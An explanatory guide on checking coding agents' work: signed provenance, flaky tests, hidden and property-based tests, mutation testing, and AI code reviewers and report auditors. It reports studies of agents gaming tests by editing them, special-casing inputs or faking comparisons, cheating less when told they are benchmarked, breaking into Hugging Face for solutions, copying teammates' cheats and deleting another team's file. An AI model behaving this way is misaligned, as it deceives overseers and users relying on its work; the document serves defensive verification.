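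in-toto (2023) is a specification for such records. The project's owner writes and signs a layout, which lists the steps for producing the software and the keys that may sign for each one. Whoever performs a step, whether a person or a script, signs a file called a link. Torres-Arias and Cappos (2019), in *in-toto security self-assessment*, explain that it contains the command and a hash of each input and output file. The accepter's software then checks that the layout has not expired, that the right keys signed every step, and that the files match from one step to the next.

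Suppose the shop's test server signs a link when the tax rate is 0.05, and the agent then mistypes the rate as 0.5. The settings file now has a different hash. If the layout requires the build to use the same files as the tests, verification fails.

The protection covers only recorded files. in-toto's *Getting started* warns that its tool does not record a file unless someone lists it, even if the command uses it. A test configuration missing from the list could change without causing a mismatch.

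SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far to trust a record of where a build came from. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero:

- At level 1, the record exists but is trivial to forge. It can still catch mistakes, such as a build from a commit that isn't in the official repository.
- At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record, so nobody can change it unnoticed after the build.
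- At level 3, the service also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps that the project defines.

The difference between levels 2 and 3 matters for agent-written code because an agent that can edit the build script controls the build steps. At level 2, the script might be able to reach the signing key and sign a false record.

A valid signature proves where a record came from and that it is intact, but not that the tests were adequate. The shop's two single-item tests could be validly signed and still miss the mixed basket. The in-toto specification sets no rules about quality, and a layout with no code review and an untrusted build server can pass verification.

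A signature also doesn't prove that the signer told the truth. Torres-Arias and Cappos describe a "fake-check", in which someone with a stolen key forges the results of a test suite. Tests are an easy target because they produce no files for a later step to compare. If the agent holds the key, its signature is no better evidence than its unsigned claim. The specification recommends separating the program that writes the records from the one that performs the steps, and a project can require signatures from more than one key.

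A small team whose only test server sends its results directly to the accepter gains little from this. Torres-Arias and Cappos say that in-toto suits projects that already have a documented or automated process, and that others may have more urgent work.

### Pass, fail and not established

A check can be inconclusive if it runs out of time, loses its network connection or tests an old copy of the code. Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, argues for three verdicts: passed, failed or inconclusive. Most agent setups Zafar has seen treat inconclusive checks as passes, because a test step that timed out reported no failures.

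Counting a missing result as a pass lowers the catch rate. Suppose a check catches 80 of 100 wrong submissions when it runs, but fails to run one time in ten. If the failed runs count as passes, it catches only 72. The real loss could be larger, because wrong code can stop a check from finishing. A submission with an endless loop, for example, would time out every time and be counted as a pass.

If a missing result counts as a fail, the agent's code is rejected even though it may be correct, and the agent might break it while looking for a fault that isn't there. Jarmak's rule is to repeat the verification without changing the work.

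Widely used software does not always distinguish the verdicts. GitHub reports a skipped job as "Success", even if the project requires that job before merging. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, when a job fails, GitHub skips the jobs that depend on it. If the project requires only a final "ready to release" job that depends on the tests, a failed test causes GitHub to skip that job and may not block the pull request. GitHub's remedy is a setting that makes the final job run even when an earlier job fails. The final job must then check the earlier results itself.

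By contrast, if GitHub skips an entire workflow because a filter excludes the files that the agent changed, the required check stays "Pending" and blocks the merge. CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* describes a company that planned to report skipped jobs as successes but then decided not to report them at all, so that required checks would have to run.

Formats for signed records also lack an accurate value for a check that could not run. autogov, a tool that uses in-toto's format for test results, lists only passed, warned and failed as possible values, and a release candidate of SLSA's verification summary allows only passed or failed. If a check could not run, a service using either format should write no record, and the accepter should treat the missing record as "not established". Other tools make finer distinctions. OpenTelemetry's *Test*, for example,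 has separate values for test runs that were skipped, stopped early or timed out.

When there are several checks, the order of the rules matters. Zafar's own review tool first looks for known problems and reports any it finds. If it finds none, but some check did not finish or could not decide, the verdict is "unsettled". The tool reports that it found no gaps only when every check has run in full.

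### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. One of Holloran's tests passed on a machine with version 24 of Node, which runs JavaScript programs, and failed twice on the server, which used version 26. The test expected a cookie to expire immediately, but the cookie survived if the program read it within the same millisecond, which only the newer version was fast enough to do.

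*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) examined about 4.9 million builds from 1,960 Java projects. Developers re-ran 52,610 of these builds, excluding cases where a build was only waiting for a maintainer's approval. Of the re-run builds, 35,634 (68%) contained a job that passed in one run and failed in another. The most common causes were flaky tests, network problems and trouble fetching dependencies.

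The 68% means that developers who suspected a result were usually right to, not that most failures are false. The flaky builds were only about 0.7% of all builds. The true share is probably higher, because the method could not detect flakiness in builds that nobody re-ran, and developers have little reason to re-run a build that passed.

Small rates add up across a large test suite. If each of n tests fails by chance with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one false failure is

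1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A suite of 1,000 tests that each fail once in 10,000 runs would reject 9.5% of correct submissions. Such tests are hard to find in advance. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) applies the same formula to repeated runs of a single test, and finds that even 1,000 runs have less than a 10% chance of exposing a test that fails once in 10,000. It suggests re-running tests a few times for each commit, more each night, and the most before a release.

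The usual response to a suspicious failure is to run the tests again. If the shop accepts any submission that passes at least one of three runs, false rejections fall from 9.5% to under 0.1%. But some real bugs are intermittent too. If a timing error in the agent's code makes the tests fail 70% of the time, the three-run rule would catch it only 34% of the time.

Retries also don't settle every case. In Ge and Zhang's data, 29% of the flaky builds needed more than one re-run before the result changed, and a few needed as many as 20. Running the failed test repeatedly on the main branch also helps. If it sometimes fails there too, the agent's change probably didn't cause the failure.

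Jarmak recommends recording each attempt separately, along with the code version, the verifier's version and the environment. A service that retries until the code passes, and keeps only that result, will gradually fill the project with code that passed by luck. The number of attempts also helps show how reliable the tests are.

The time developers lose to flaky tests matters more than the machine time spent re-running them. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites an industrial study in which developers spent at least 2.5% of their productive time on flaky tests, while the cost of re-running them was negligible by comparison.

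Some programs produce different results on each run by design, so a re-run's result has to be compared with a range instead of a single expected value. Zafar describes a study by Xinya Du in which Claude Code had to repair a script for training a small language model. Du ran each repaired script again and accepted the repair if the model's error fell within the range for the original, bug-free script.

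A result can also change because something outside the code has changed. One of Holloran's pull requests passed a security check at 03:13 and correctly failed it at 03:20 with no new commit, because someone had published a warning about one of its dependencies in between. Checks that use live data need a timestamp and another run just before merging.

### Deployments and database changes

Re-running tests can't show whether a deployment worked, because a deployment changes something outside the repository. A health check isn't enough either, since a service can be healthy while running old code. The accepter should query the hosting system for the commit it is running and compare that with the accepted hash. Jarmak recommends doing this through a read-only account.

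For a database change, the script can first apply the change to an isolated copy. If the shop's agent adds a tax category to every product, the script would then confirm that the new column exists, that no products have disappeared and that books have the right category. After the real change, the accepter checks the same facts in the live database. A success message from the agent's command is weaker evidence, because the command may have run against the wrong database.

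Rerunning an agent's tests does no harm, but repeating its refund command pays the customer twice. Repeating a request is also risky when the connection fails after the agent sends it, because the change may already have gone through. Jarmak tested this by stopping a program after it had requested a change to an outside system but before it had recorded the result. A simple recovery routine sent the request again and reported success. A more careful one did not resend it, marked the outcome as unresolved and stopped until someone could check.

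## Tests the agent cannot see or change

A clean re-run shows that the delivered code passes the tests, but a test suite tries only a small sample of the inputs a program could receive. Passing is good evidence that the code is correct if wrong code would probably fail at least one test. Wrong code is no longer likely to fail when the agent that wrote it can edit the tests or fit the code to them.

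Suppose the shop's code applies the first item's tax rate to the whole order, and the project has one test for a mixed basket, which expects $4.50 in tax on a $10 book and a $20 lamp. The test fails. The agent could correct the calculation, but it could also change the expected value to $1.50 or add a rule that returns $4.50 for exactly that basket. Any of these changes makes the suite pass, but only the corrected calculation charges other customers properly. Restoring the test files from a trusted copy would expose the changed value but not the special rule.

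An agent can fit its code to the tests without meaning to. If it keeps revising the code until the tests pass, it is selecting for code that passes those tests, so a pass is weaker evidence that the code handles other inputs correctly.

### Tests that contradict the request

Shortcuts are hard to count because they pass the tests, just as honest solutions do. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) takes programming tasks from existing benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written request, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. For example, the request might be for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 isn't prime.

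The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real open-source projects. In the "one-off" version of each task, one test expected a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, the original test remained alongside a new one that contradicted it. An AI model altered the tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original fix and on the unrepaired code, and removed any that either version of the code could pass.

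The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions discouraged editing the tests and told them to stop if they found a flawed one. Even so, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles.

These rates describe models from 2025, but the kinds of shortcut are still useful to know. *ImpossibleBench* found four: editing the tests, making comparisons succeed whatever the values, giving different answers to repeated calls, and recognising the test's input. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four.

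Several changes reduced cheating:

- Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting puzzles from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%.
- An option to stop and flag the task for a person cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.
- Read-only tests prevented editing but not the other shortcuts.
- Hidden tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero.

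Agents that couldn't see the tests solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored their performance. A team can therefore let the agent work with ordinary tests and keep a separate hidden set for acceptance.

Detecting shortcuts afterwards worked less well than preventing them. AI monitors that read the agents' transcripts flagged 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

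### How often current agents cheat

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the rates for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

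| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The low rates at the top also don't prove that cheating has fallen since 2025, because *ImpossibleBench* used tasks with no honest solution. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tricks with tests. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

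Agents may also behave better when they know someone is measuring them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task built to tempt Claude Fable 5.2 into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

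The rule for accepting work also matters. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Many teams use a similar rule for merging code.

The models at the top of the table probably produce more wrong code through ordinary mistakes than through cheating, and an independent oracle can catch both.

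### Four independent oracles

| Oracle | What it needs | Procedure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden acceptance tests | The original request | Someone other than the author writes tests from the request, and a separate service runs them on the delivered commit | A pass or fail for each test | The tests may require unstated behaviour or miss wrong code |
| Differential testing | A reference program and a set of inputs | Run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs | The inputs on which they differ | Both programs may contain the same error |
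| Property-based testing | A rule that correct code always obeys, and a generator of inputs | Generate many inputs and check the rule on each | An input that breaks the rule, or none found | Wrong code may obey the rule, or the generator may miss the inputs that matter |
| Formal proof | A precise specification, the code, and assumptions about where it will run | A program checks every step of an argument that the code meets the specification | A guarantee for every input the specification covers, or no proof | The specification or the assumptions may be wrong |

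### Hidden acceptance tests

For the shop, a tester would read the owner's request before seeing the agent's code, and use only that request to work out the tax on a book, on a lamp, and on both together in either order.

The tests have to be out of the agent's reach, not just missing from its folder. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face looking for the reference solutions to their test. The agent's code is also a risk, because it runs alongside the hidden tests and could read them or interfere with their comparisons. It is safer to run that code in one process, pass its answer as plain text to another, and compare it with the expected value there.

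Even professionally built hidden tests are often flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark whose hidden tests grade changes to real software projects. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends using it.

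The flaws fell into four groups:

- Some tests insisted on details of the code that the request never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions.
- Some requests left out behaviour that the tests required and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Some tests checked too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work could pass.
- Some requests pointed the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

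OpenAI says the overly strict tests arose because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. The AI reviewers had more trouble spotting tests that checked too little. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common label was insufficient coverage, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

Other audits show wrong or unusable code passing tests. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark, which found that 7.8% of the fixes counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. METR (2025) tested early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but couldn't easily be used as it was, because of problems with its test coverage, formatting or general quality, which tests of behaviour don't measure.

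Before relying on hidden tests, a team can check whether they accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. The tests should fail on the unchanged code and on a few deliberately wrong solutions, and pass on at least two correct solutions with different structures. Someone should also be able to trace every expected value to the request. If a test requires gift cards to be tax-free and the owner never said so, the team should ask the owner instead of rejecting the agent's work.

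### How hidden tests leak

Each result the agent receives exposes more of the hidden tests. A message such as "book then lamp: expected 4.50, got 1.50" reveals the whole test. Krentsel and colleagues point out that the agent can learn more about what the evaluator rewards from every failure, score or review comment.

Even a bare "fail" helps an agent that can try again. If a check catches wrong submissions with probability c, and the agent makes k wrong submissions whose results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

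1 − cᵏ.

If hidden tests catch 80% of wrong submissions, a single wrong submission has a 20% chance of passing, but with five independent ones there is a 67% chance that at least one passes. Real attempts aren't independent. An agent that repeats the same mistake will keep failing, whereas detailed feedback makes a false pass more likely because it helps the agent tailor its code to the tests.

*ImpossibleBench* measured the effects of feedback, although its agents could see the tests. Allowing several submissions raised the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

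Krentsel and colleagues recommend basing the final evaluation on inputs withheld from development. A team could keep two hidden test sets, one for feedback and another only for the final decision. When the code fails a feedback test, the team could tell the agent which requirement the code broke, such as the tax on mixed baskets, without giving the test's values. If the agent fails the final set and receives the details, those tests are no longer hidden, and the next attempt needs new ones.

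Tests can also leak through other agents' work. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A team running several agents should therefore keep rejected shortcuts out of any record the agents share.

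### Comparing with a reference program

Differential testing removes the need to work out expected values by hand. It is most useful when the new program should behave exactly like an existing one, such as when an agent has rewritten the old program in another language or made it faster. The team can then run thousands of past inputs through both versions and compare the outputs.

The shop's old checkout is a valid reference for baskets without books, because the request doesn't change their tax. If the old and new checkouts give different results for a lamp and a chair, the agent has probably broken something. The tax on books is supposed to change, so the shop needs another reference for those, such as its accountant's spreadsheet.

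When programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks if they share an origin, for example if the same model wrote them.

### Checking general rules

Property-based testing checks a rule instead of individual expected answers. For the shop, one rule is that changing the order of the items must not change the tax. The faulty code breaks this rule because it charges $1.50 if the book comes first and $6.00 if the lamp does. The tester doesn't need to know that the right answer is $4.50 to catch the error. When a tool finds a failing input, it usually tries to shrink that input, for example from a basket of thirty items to the two that cause the problem.

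The test needs a rule that wrong code would break. The rule that tax is never negative doesn't catch the faulty checkout, because the checkout obeys it. The rule about the order of items can also miss errors, such as a program charging 5% tax on books when the law requires 8%.

The generator matters just as much, because one that makes only single-item baskets will never expose the error. Purely random inputs can also miss rare bugs. A bug that affects one basket in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 random baskets. Testers usually steer the generator towards inputs likely to trigger bugs, such as baskets with several tax rates.

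### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas the other methods test a sample. Unusually, the agent can also safely write the proof itself, because a small program checks each step and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

However, the agent should not write the statement it has to prove, because it may build in its own misreading of the task. The shop's accepter might require that, for every basket, the tax equals the sum of each item's price times the rate for its category. The accepter also has to check the proof's assumptions, because an agent could assume the difficult part instead of proving it.

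Mathematicians face the same problem when they translate a proof into a form that a computer can check. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes how researchers compared an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid motion with its version in Lean, a language for checking proofs. The Lean version needed a stronger assumption at one point, so it established a weaker result than the written proof. The researchers concluded only that the Lean code hadn't verified the written proof as presented, not that the proof was wrong.

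Krentsel and colleagues give a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers as an example of something that can have a complete specification. There are only 65,536 possible pairs, and arithmetic fixes the right answer for each. Even so, a circuit proven to add correctly could still be too slow or overheat.

### A database that stored nothing

Most software is harder to specify. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The benchmark generated them by a predictable method, so the program saved only the starting number and recalculated each value on request.

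Krentsel and colleagues attribute this to two separate gaps. The requirement gap, as they call it, is the difference between what users want and the written requirements. The researchers admit that they hadn't thought to require the database to keep whatever values its users supply. The model gap is the difference between the test conditions and real use. The benchmark lacked the unpredictable values that real users supply.

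The incomplete requirements and the predictable test data were separate gaps, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. Adding a written requirement to store arbitrary values would not have exposed the trick if the test data had stayed predictable. A formal proof would only have shown that the program met the incomplete requirements. Comparing the program with the old database on the same predictable data would have found no difference.

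A property-based test could have caught the fault by saving unpredictable values and checking that the database returned them. But someone would have had to think of that test, and more reviewers reading the same requirements might not have thought of it. Krentsel and colleagues therefore propose repairing the requirement and the benchmark together, checking returned values against saved ones in live use, and releasing the new version to a small group first.

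### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects errors. A tool makes many "mutants", which are copies of a working program with one small change each, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. The tool runs the tests on every mutant, and a mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails. *ImpossibleBench* applied the idea in reverse, altering the tests instead of the code.

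Some changes make no difference to what the program does. If the shop's code charges tax on prices above $0, changing this to prices of $0 or more has no effect, because the tax on $0 is $0 anyway. No test could kill this equivalent mutant, so the score leaves it out:

mutation score = killed mutants ÷ non-equivalent mutants.

Suppose a tool makes 50 mutants of a correct version of the checkout. Five are equivalent, and the tests kill 36 of the other 45, so the score is 36 ÷ 45, or 80%. The nine survivors show where the tests are weak. One uses the first item's tax rate for every item. It survives because every test has only one item in the basket, and adding a test with items taxed at different rates would kill it.

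Someone usually has to decide which surviving mutants are equivalent to the original code. Each mutant also needs its own test run, so with a ten-minute test suite, 50 mutants take more than eight hours on one machine. A team can save time by mutating only the lines that the agent changed.

A mutation score measures the share of small, deliberate changes to existing code that the tests catch, not the share of real mistakes. It can't reveal a missing feature, because if the checkout ignores gift cards entirely, there is no gift-card code to mutate. Bhardwaj and colleagues' checks had a similar limit, since they did worse on new kinds of damage.

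### Giving testing techniques to agents

These techniques have long been standard, so a team might just tell the coding agent to use them. The programmer Dan Luu (2026) tried this in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* by having GPT-5.6 Sol write a program for Zstd, a data compression format. He compared 26 prompts, most of which named a technique or tool, and four "skills", which are instruction files an agent can load. He ran each of these 30 conditions 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at a higher setting, then measured how many runs passed every test in a hidden suite.

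No condition did much better than the rest, and agents with no testing instructions did well above average. Agents told to write tests before code (test-driven development) wrote twice as many tests, but their programs were below average. Differential testing came third from last. Luu's own short skill, with instructions to look for likely mistakes and choose inputs that would expose them, scored highest, although the agents ignored much of it.

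The results don't show that the techniques are ineffective, because the agents hardly used them:

- In the differential testing runs, none of the agents wrote two full programs to compare. They often wrote the same code twice, with the same bug in both copies.
- With QuickCheck, a property-based testing library, 63 of 160 runs checked only one property.
- Agents that used proof tools mostly proved facts that had little to do with the likely bugs. Some proofs merely restated their own assumptions.
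- Agents told to use mutation testing rarely did.

The agents' ordinary tests had a similar weakness. Zstd requires a program to read some data in reverse order. Many agents got this wrong and tested it with data that was the same in both directions, so the test passed. In one run, the agent had identified the reversal as risky and audited it, but still tested it with data like this.

Testing techniques could work well when agents used them properly. In the fuzzing condition, which asked for tests with randomised inputs, most agents sent random bytes that the program rejected immediately. Only 10 of 160 runs generated realistic, structured data, but half of those runs found real bugs.

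Luu warns against reading much into the exact ranking. He wrote up the experiment quickly. It used one model and mainly one task, although 40 runs per condition on an email protocol gave similar results. He has also found that agents test much better when a person sets up a sensible structure and corrects them along the way. A team that wants an agent to apply a technique, not just name it in the work report, has to supply the key parts, such as the reference program, the rule to check or the generator of difficult inputs.

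## AI models as code reviewers and report auditors

Hidden tests, reference programs and general rules all take people time to prepare. Having a second AI model check the first one's work takes less of their time. The second model can review the code or audit the first model's report, which are quite different jobs.

A code reviewer reads the request and the code to judge whether the code is correct, while a report auditor reads the work report and the trajectory to judge whether the report is true. Suppose the shop's agent writes, "Mixed baskets tested, all correct." The reviewer has to work out that the tax on a book and a lamp should be $4.50 and that the code charges $1.50. The auditor only has to search the trajectory for a test with a mixed basket and find none.

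### Ten models review finished code

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) introduce BOBA-Bench, a benchmark that turns the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into requests for coding agents and grades the results with hidden tests. They also used it to test models as code reviewers. From each of ten models, they took 109 implementations that the model had submitted as complete but that failed the request's hidden tests or broke something that had worked before. They paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each of the ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations.

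Each review took place in a fresh container, where the reviewer could write and run its own tests, with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of tool time. The researchers removed anything from the commit history that could identify the author. The reviewer had to accept, reject or abstain.

Youden's index combines a reviewer's two error rates into one number. It is the catch rate minus the false rejection rate:

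J = c − f.

A perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer that accepts everything, rejects everything or flips a coin scores 0, because it rejects correct code at the same rate as wrong code.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
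| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |

Reviews that ended without a verdict count against the reviewer, which is why the two GLM models score lower than their other figures imply.

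Seven of the reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were strict, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code, so their strictness did little to lower the share of accepted code that was wrong. If a team receives 100 submissions, 30 of them wrong, and accepts whatever Claude Opus 5.5 accepts, it ends up with about 23 wrong submissions and 65 correct ones, so 26% of its accepted code is wrong instead of 30%. With GPT-6 Astra, it ends up with about 12 wrong and 29 correct, so 29% is still wrong, and it has rejected most of the correct code.

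Being able to run the code made little difference. The reviewers' tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, but they failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs.

The requests may be part of the problem. AI models wrote them from the developers' tests, and although three other models had to agree that each request was specific enough, no person has reviewed them. When four models wrote tests from a request alone, the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of the models' test suites. Either the models misread the requests, or the requests left out details that the hidden tests check. If the requests left out details, some of the implementations marked wrong were reasonable answers to an incomplete request.

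### Reviewers that did better

Claude Opus 5.5 scored much higher in another experiment from November 2026. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewers could read the project, run commands and write tests, but had no internet access and could not see the official fix.

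At its high effort setting, which makes the model do more work before it answers, Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% of the correct ones, for a Youden's index of 0.49. At low effort it accepted 67% of the wrong changes. Most of the improvement came between low and medium effort, and high effort caught only one more wrong change than medium. A high-effort review cost about 12 cents. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, accepted 51% of the wrong changes and rejected 11% of the correct ones at high effort, and each review cost less than a cent.

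The reviewers' real performance may have been better, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Only six clearly violated the report, and Opus 5.5 caught five of those at medium and high effort. These judgements are tentative because an AI model made them after the results were known. Across all models and settings, the reviewers accepted wrong changes 290 times, but in 111 of those reviews their comments described the defect. A team that reads only the verdicts would miss those comments.

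Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that reviews agents' changes this way. The team still concluded that no setting was a strong gate.

AI reviewers can also make very few errors. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models judge short Python and Java functions without running them. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy functions and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones, for an index of about 0.95.

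Those figures depend on extensive checking of the labels. Farrag first measured a false rejection rate of 10.6%, but many of those rejections turned out to be right. When he looked for inputs that would break the functions labeled correct, he found 79 functions with real defects, some of which only appear with very large numbers.

| Reviewer | Wrong code under review | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's index |
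|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and Gupta, Claude Opus 5.5 | Work that agents had submitted as complete | 77% | 8% | 0.15 |
| Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort | Agents' changes that had passed a benchmark's tests | 45% | 6% | 0.49 |
| Farrag, six models without tools | Short functions, mostly with planted bugs | 1% | 4% | 0.95 |
| Farrag, one agent with tools | Short functions, mostly with planted bugs | 0% | 18% | 0.82 |

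The same model scored 0.15 in one experiment and 0.49 in another, so the difference must come from the code, the labels or the set-up. One possible cause is the amount of code to review. The developers' own changes have a median of 73 changed lines in BOBA-Bench and 7 in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Shen and colleagues used. Farrag's programs were single functions short enough for a reviewer to read quickly.

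How the researchers chose the wrong code probably matters more. A planted bug can be as obvious as a minus sign in place of a plus. The wrong code in the other two experiments had already passed a check, by either its author or the benchmark, and checks remove the obvious errors first. Someone deciding whether to accept an agent's work also sees only what the agent thought good enough to submit, so the two lower results are the better guide.

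The last row of the table shows how a reviewer that can run code can still go wrong. Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent run code while it reviewed 300 functions. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy functions but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, although Farrag corrected the labels less thoroughly for this test. It used commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of those, it began by replacing the function with its own fix, ran only the fix, and ended by rejecting the original. A working fix doesn't prove that the original was broken. A team can instead require the reviewer to provide an input on which the submitted code fails, and then run the code on that input themselves.

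### Auditing the report

The best evidence on report auditing comes from FaithDetector, a tool Yang and colleagues built to find unfaithful claims. It runs on GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that did badly as code reviewers in BOBA-Bench.

FaithDetector receives the complete work report and the part of the session before it. It picks out the checkable claims and compares each one with the records. It is instructed to look for the four categories of error that the researchers found in disputed claims. For every claim, it returns a verdict of faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. It does not receive what the user wrote after the report, because a complaint would reveal the answer.

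The researchers compared the auditor with a simple prompt to the same model: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both had the same reports and records. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the auditor flagged. Precision is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful.

| | FaithDetector | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
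| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 2.2% | 4.2% |

FaithDetector scores about 0.85 on Youden's index, and the simple prompt scores about 0.56. FaithDetector caught the "infinite scroll" that was really a "Load more" button, which the simple prompt missed. The detailed instructions probably explain some of the difference, but the two methods also differed in other ways. For example, FaithDetector required a verdict on each claim, while the simple prompt let the model mention whatever it noticed. The experiment can't separate these effects.

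The chance of a mistaken flag also grows with the number of claims in a report. If mistaken flags are independent, about 13% of reports with six true claims would get at least one. In one case, an agent said that installing a project's packages had created a certain file. The human annotators accepted this because the file had not existed before and the installation succeeded, but FaithDetector mistakenly flagged the claim because the agent never checked that the file was there.

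The second researcher only checked the first one's labels and did not label the reports from scratch. The test left out claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the records, and those may be the hardest. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels could contain the same errors as the detector's output. If both missed the same false claim, the test would count it as a success or leave it out.

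Auditing a report is probably easier than reviewing code because the evidence for or against a claim is usually in the record. An auditor checking a claim such as "all 225 tests pass" knows what to look for and doesn't need to know how the software should behave. A code reviewer has to work out the correct behaviour, then think of a case where the code departs from it.

But the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. FaithDetector's labels came from people who had read the same records as the detector, while the code reviewers had to predict the results of hidden tests. A fair comparison would give one model both jobs on the same submissions, and none of these studies did that.

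A report can also be accurate when the code is wrong. If the shop's agent truthfully writes that the book test and the lamp test both pass, an auditor should approve the report, even though the checkout still gets the mixed basket wrong. If the agent could have tampered with the log, the audit doesn't even establish that the tests passed. It is therefore reasonable to ask for new evidence when an audit flags a claim, but not to merge the code just because the audit flagged nothing.

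### When two reviewers miss the same error

Adding a second reviewer to make up for a weak one helps less if both miss the same errors. The same is true of repeated runs of one verifier.

Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of wrong submissions that the two reviewers miss. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if a miss by one says nothing about whether the other will miss too, and 1 if they miss exactly the same submissions. The share that both miss is

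m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

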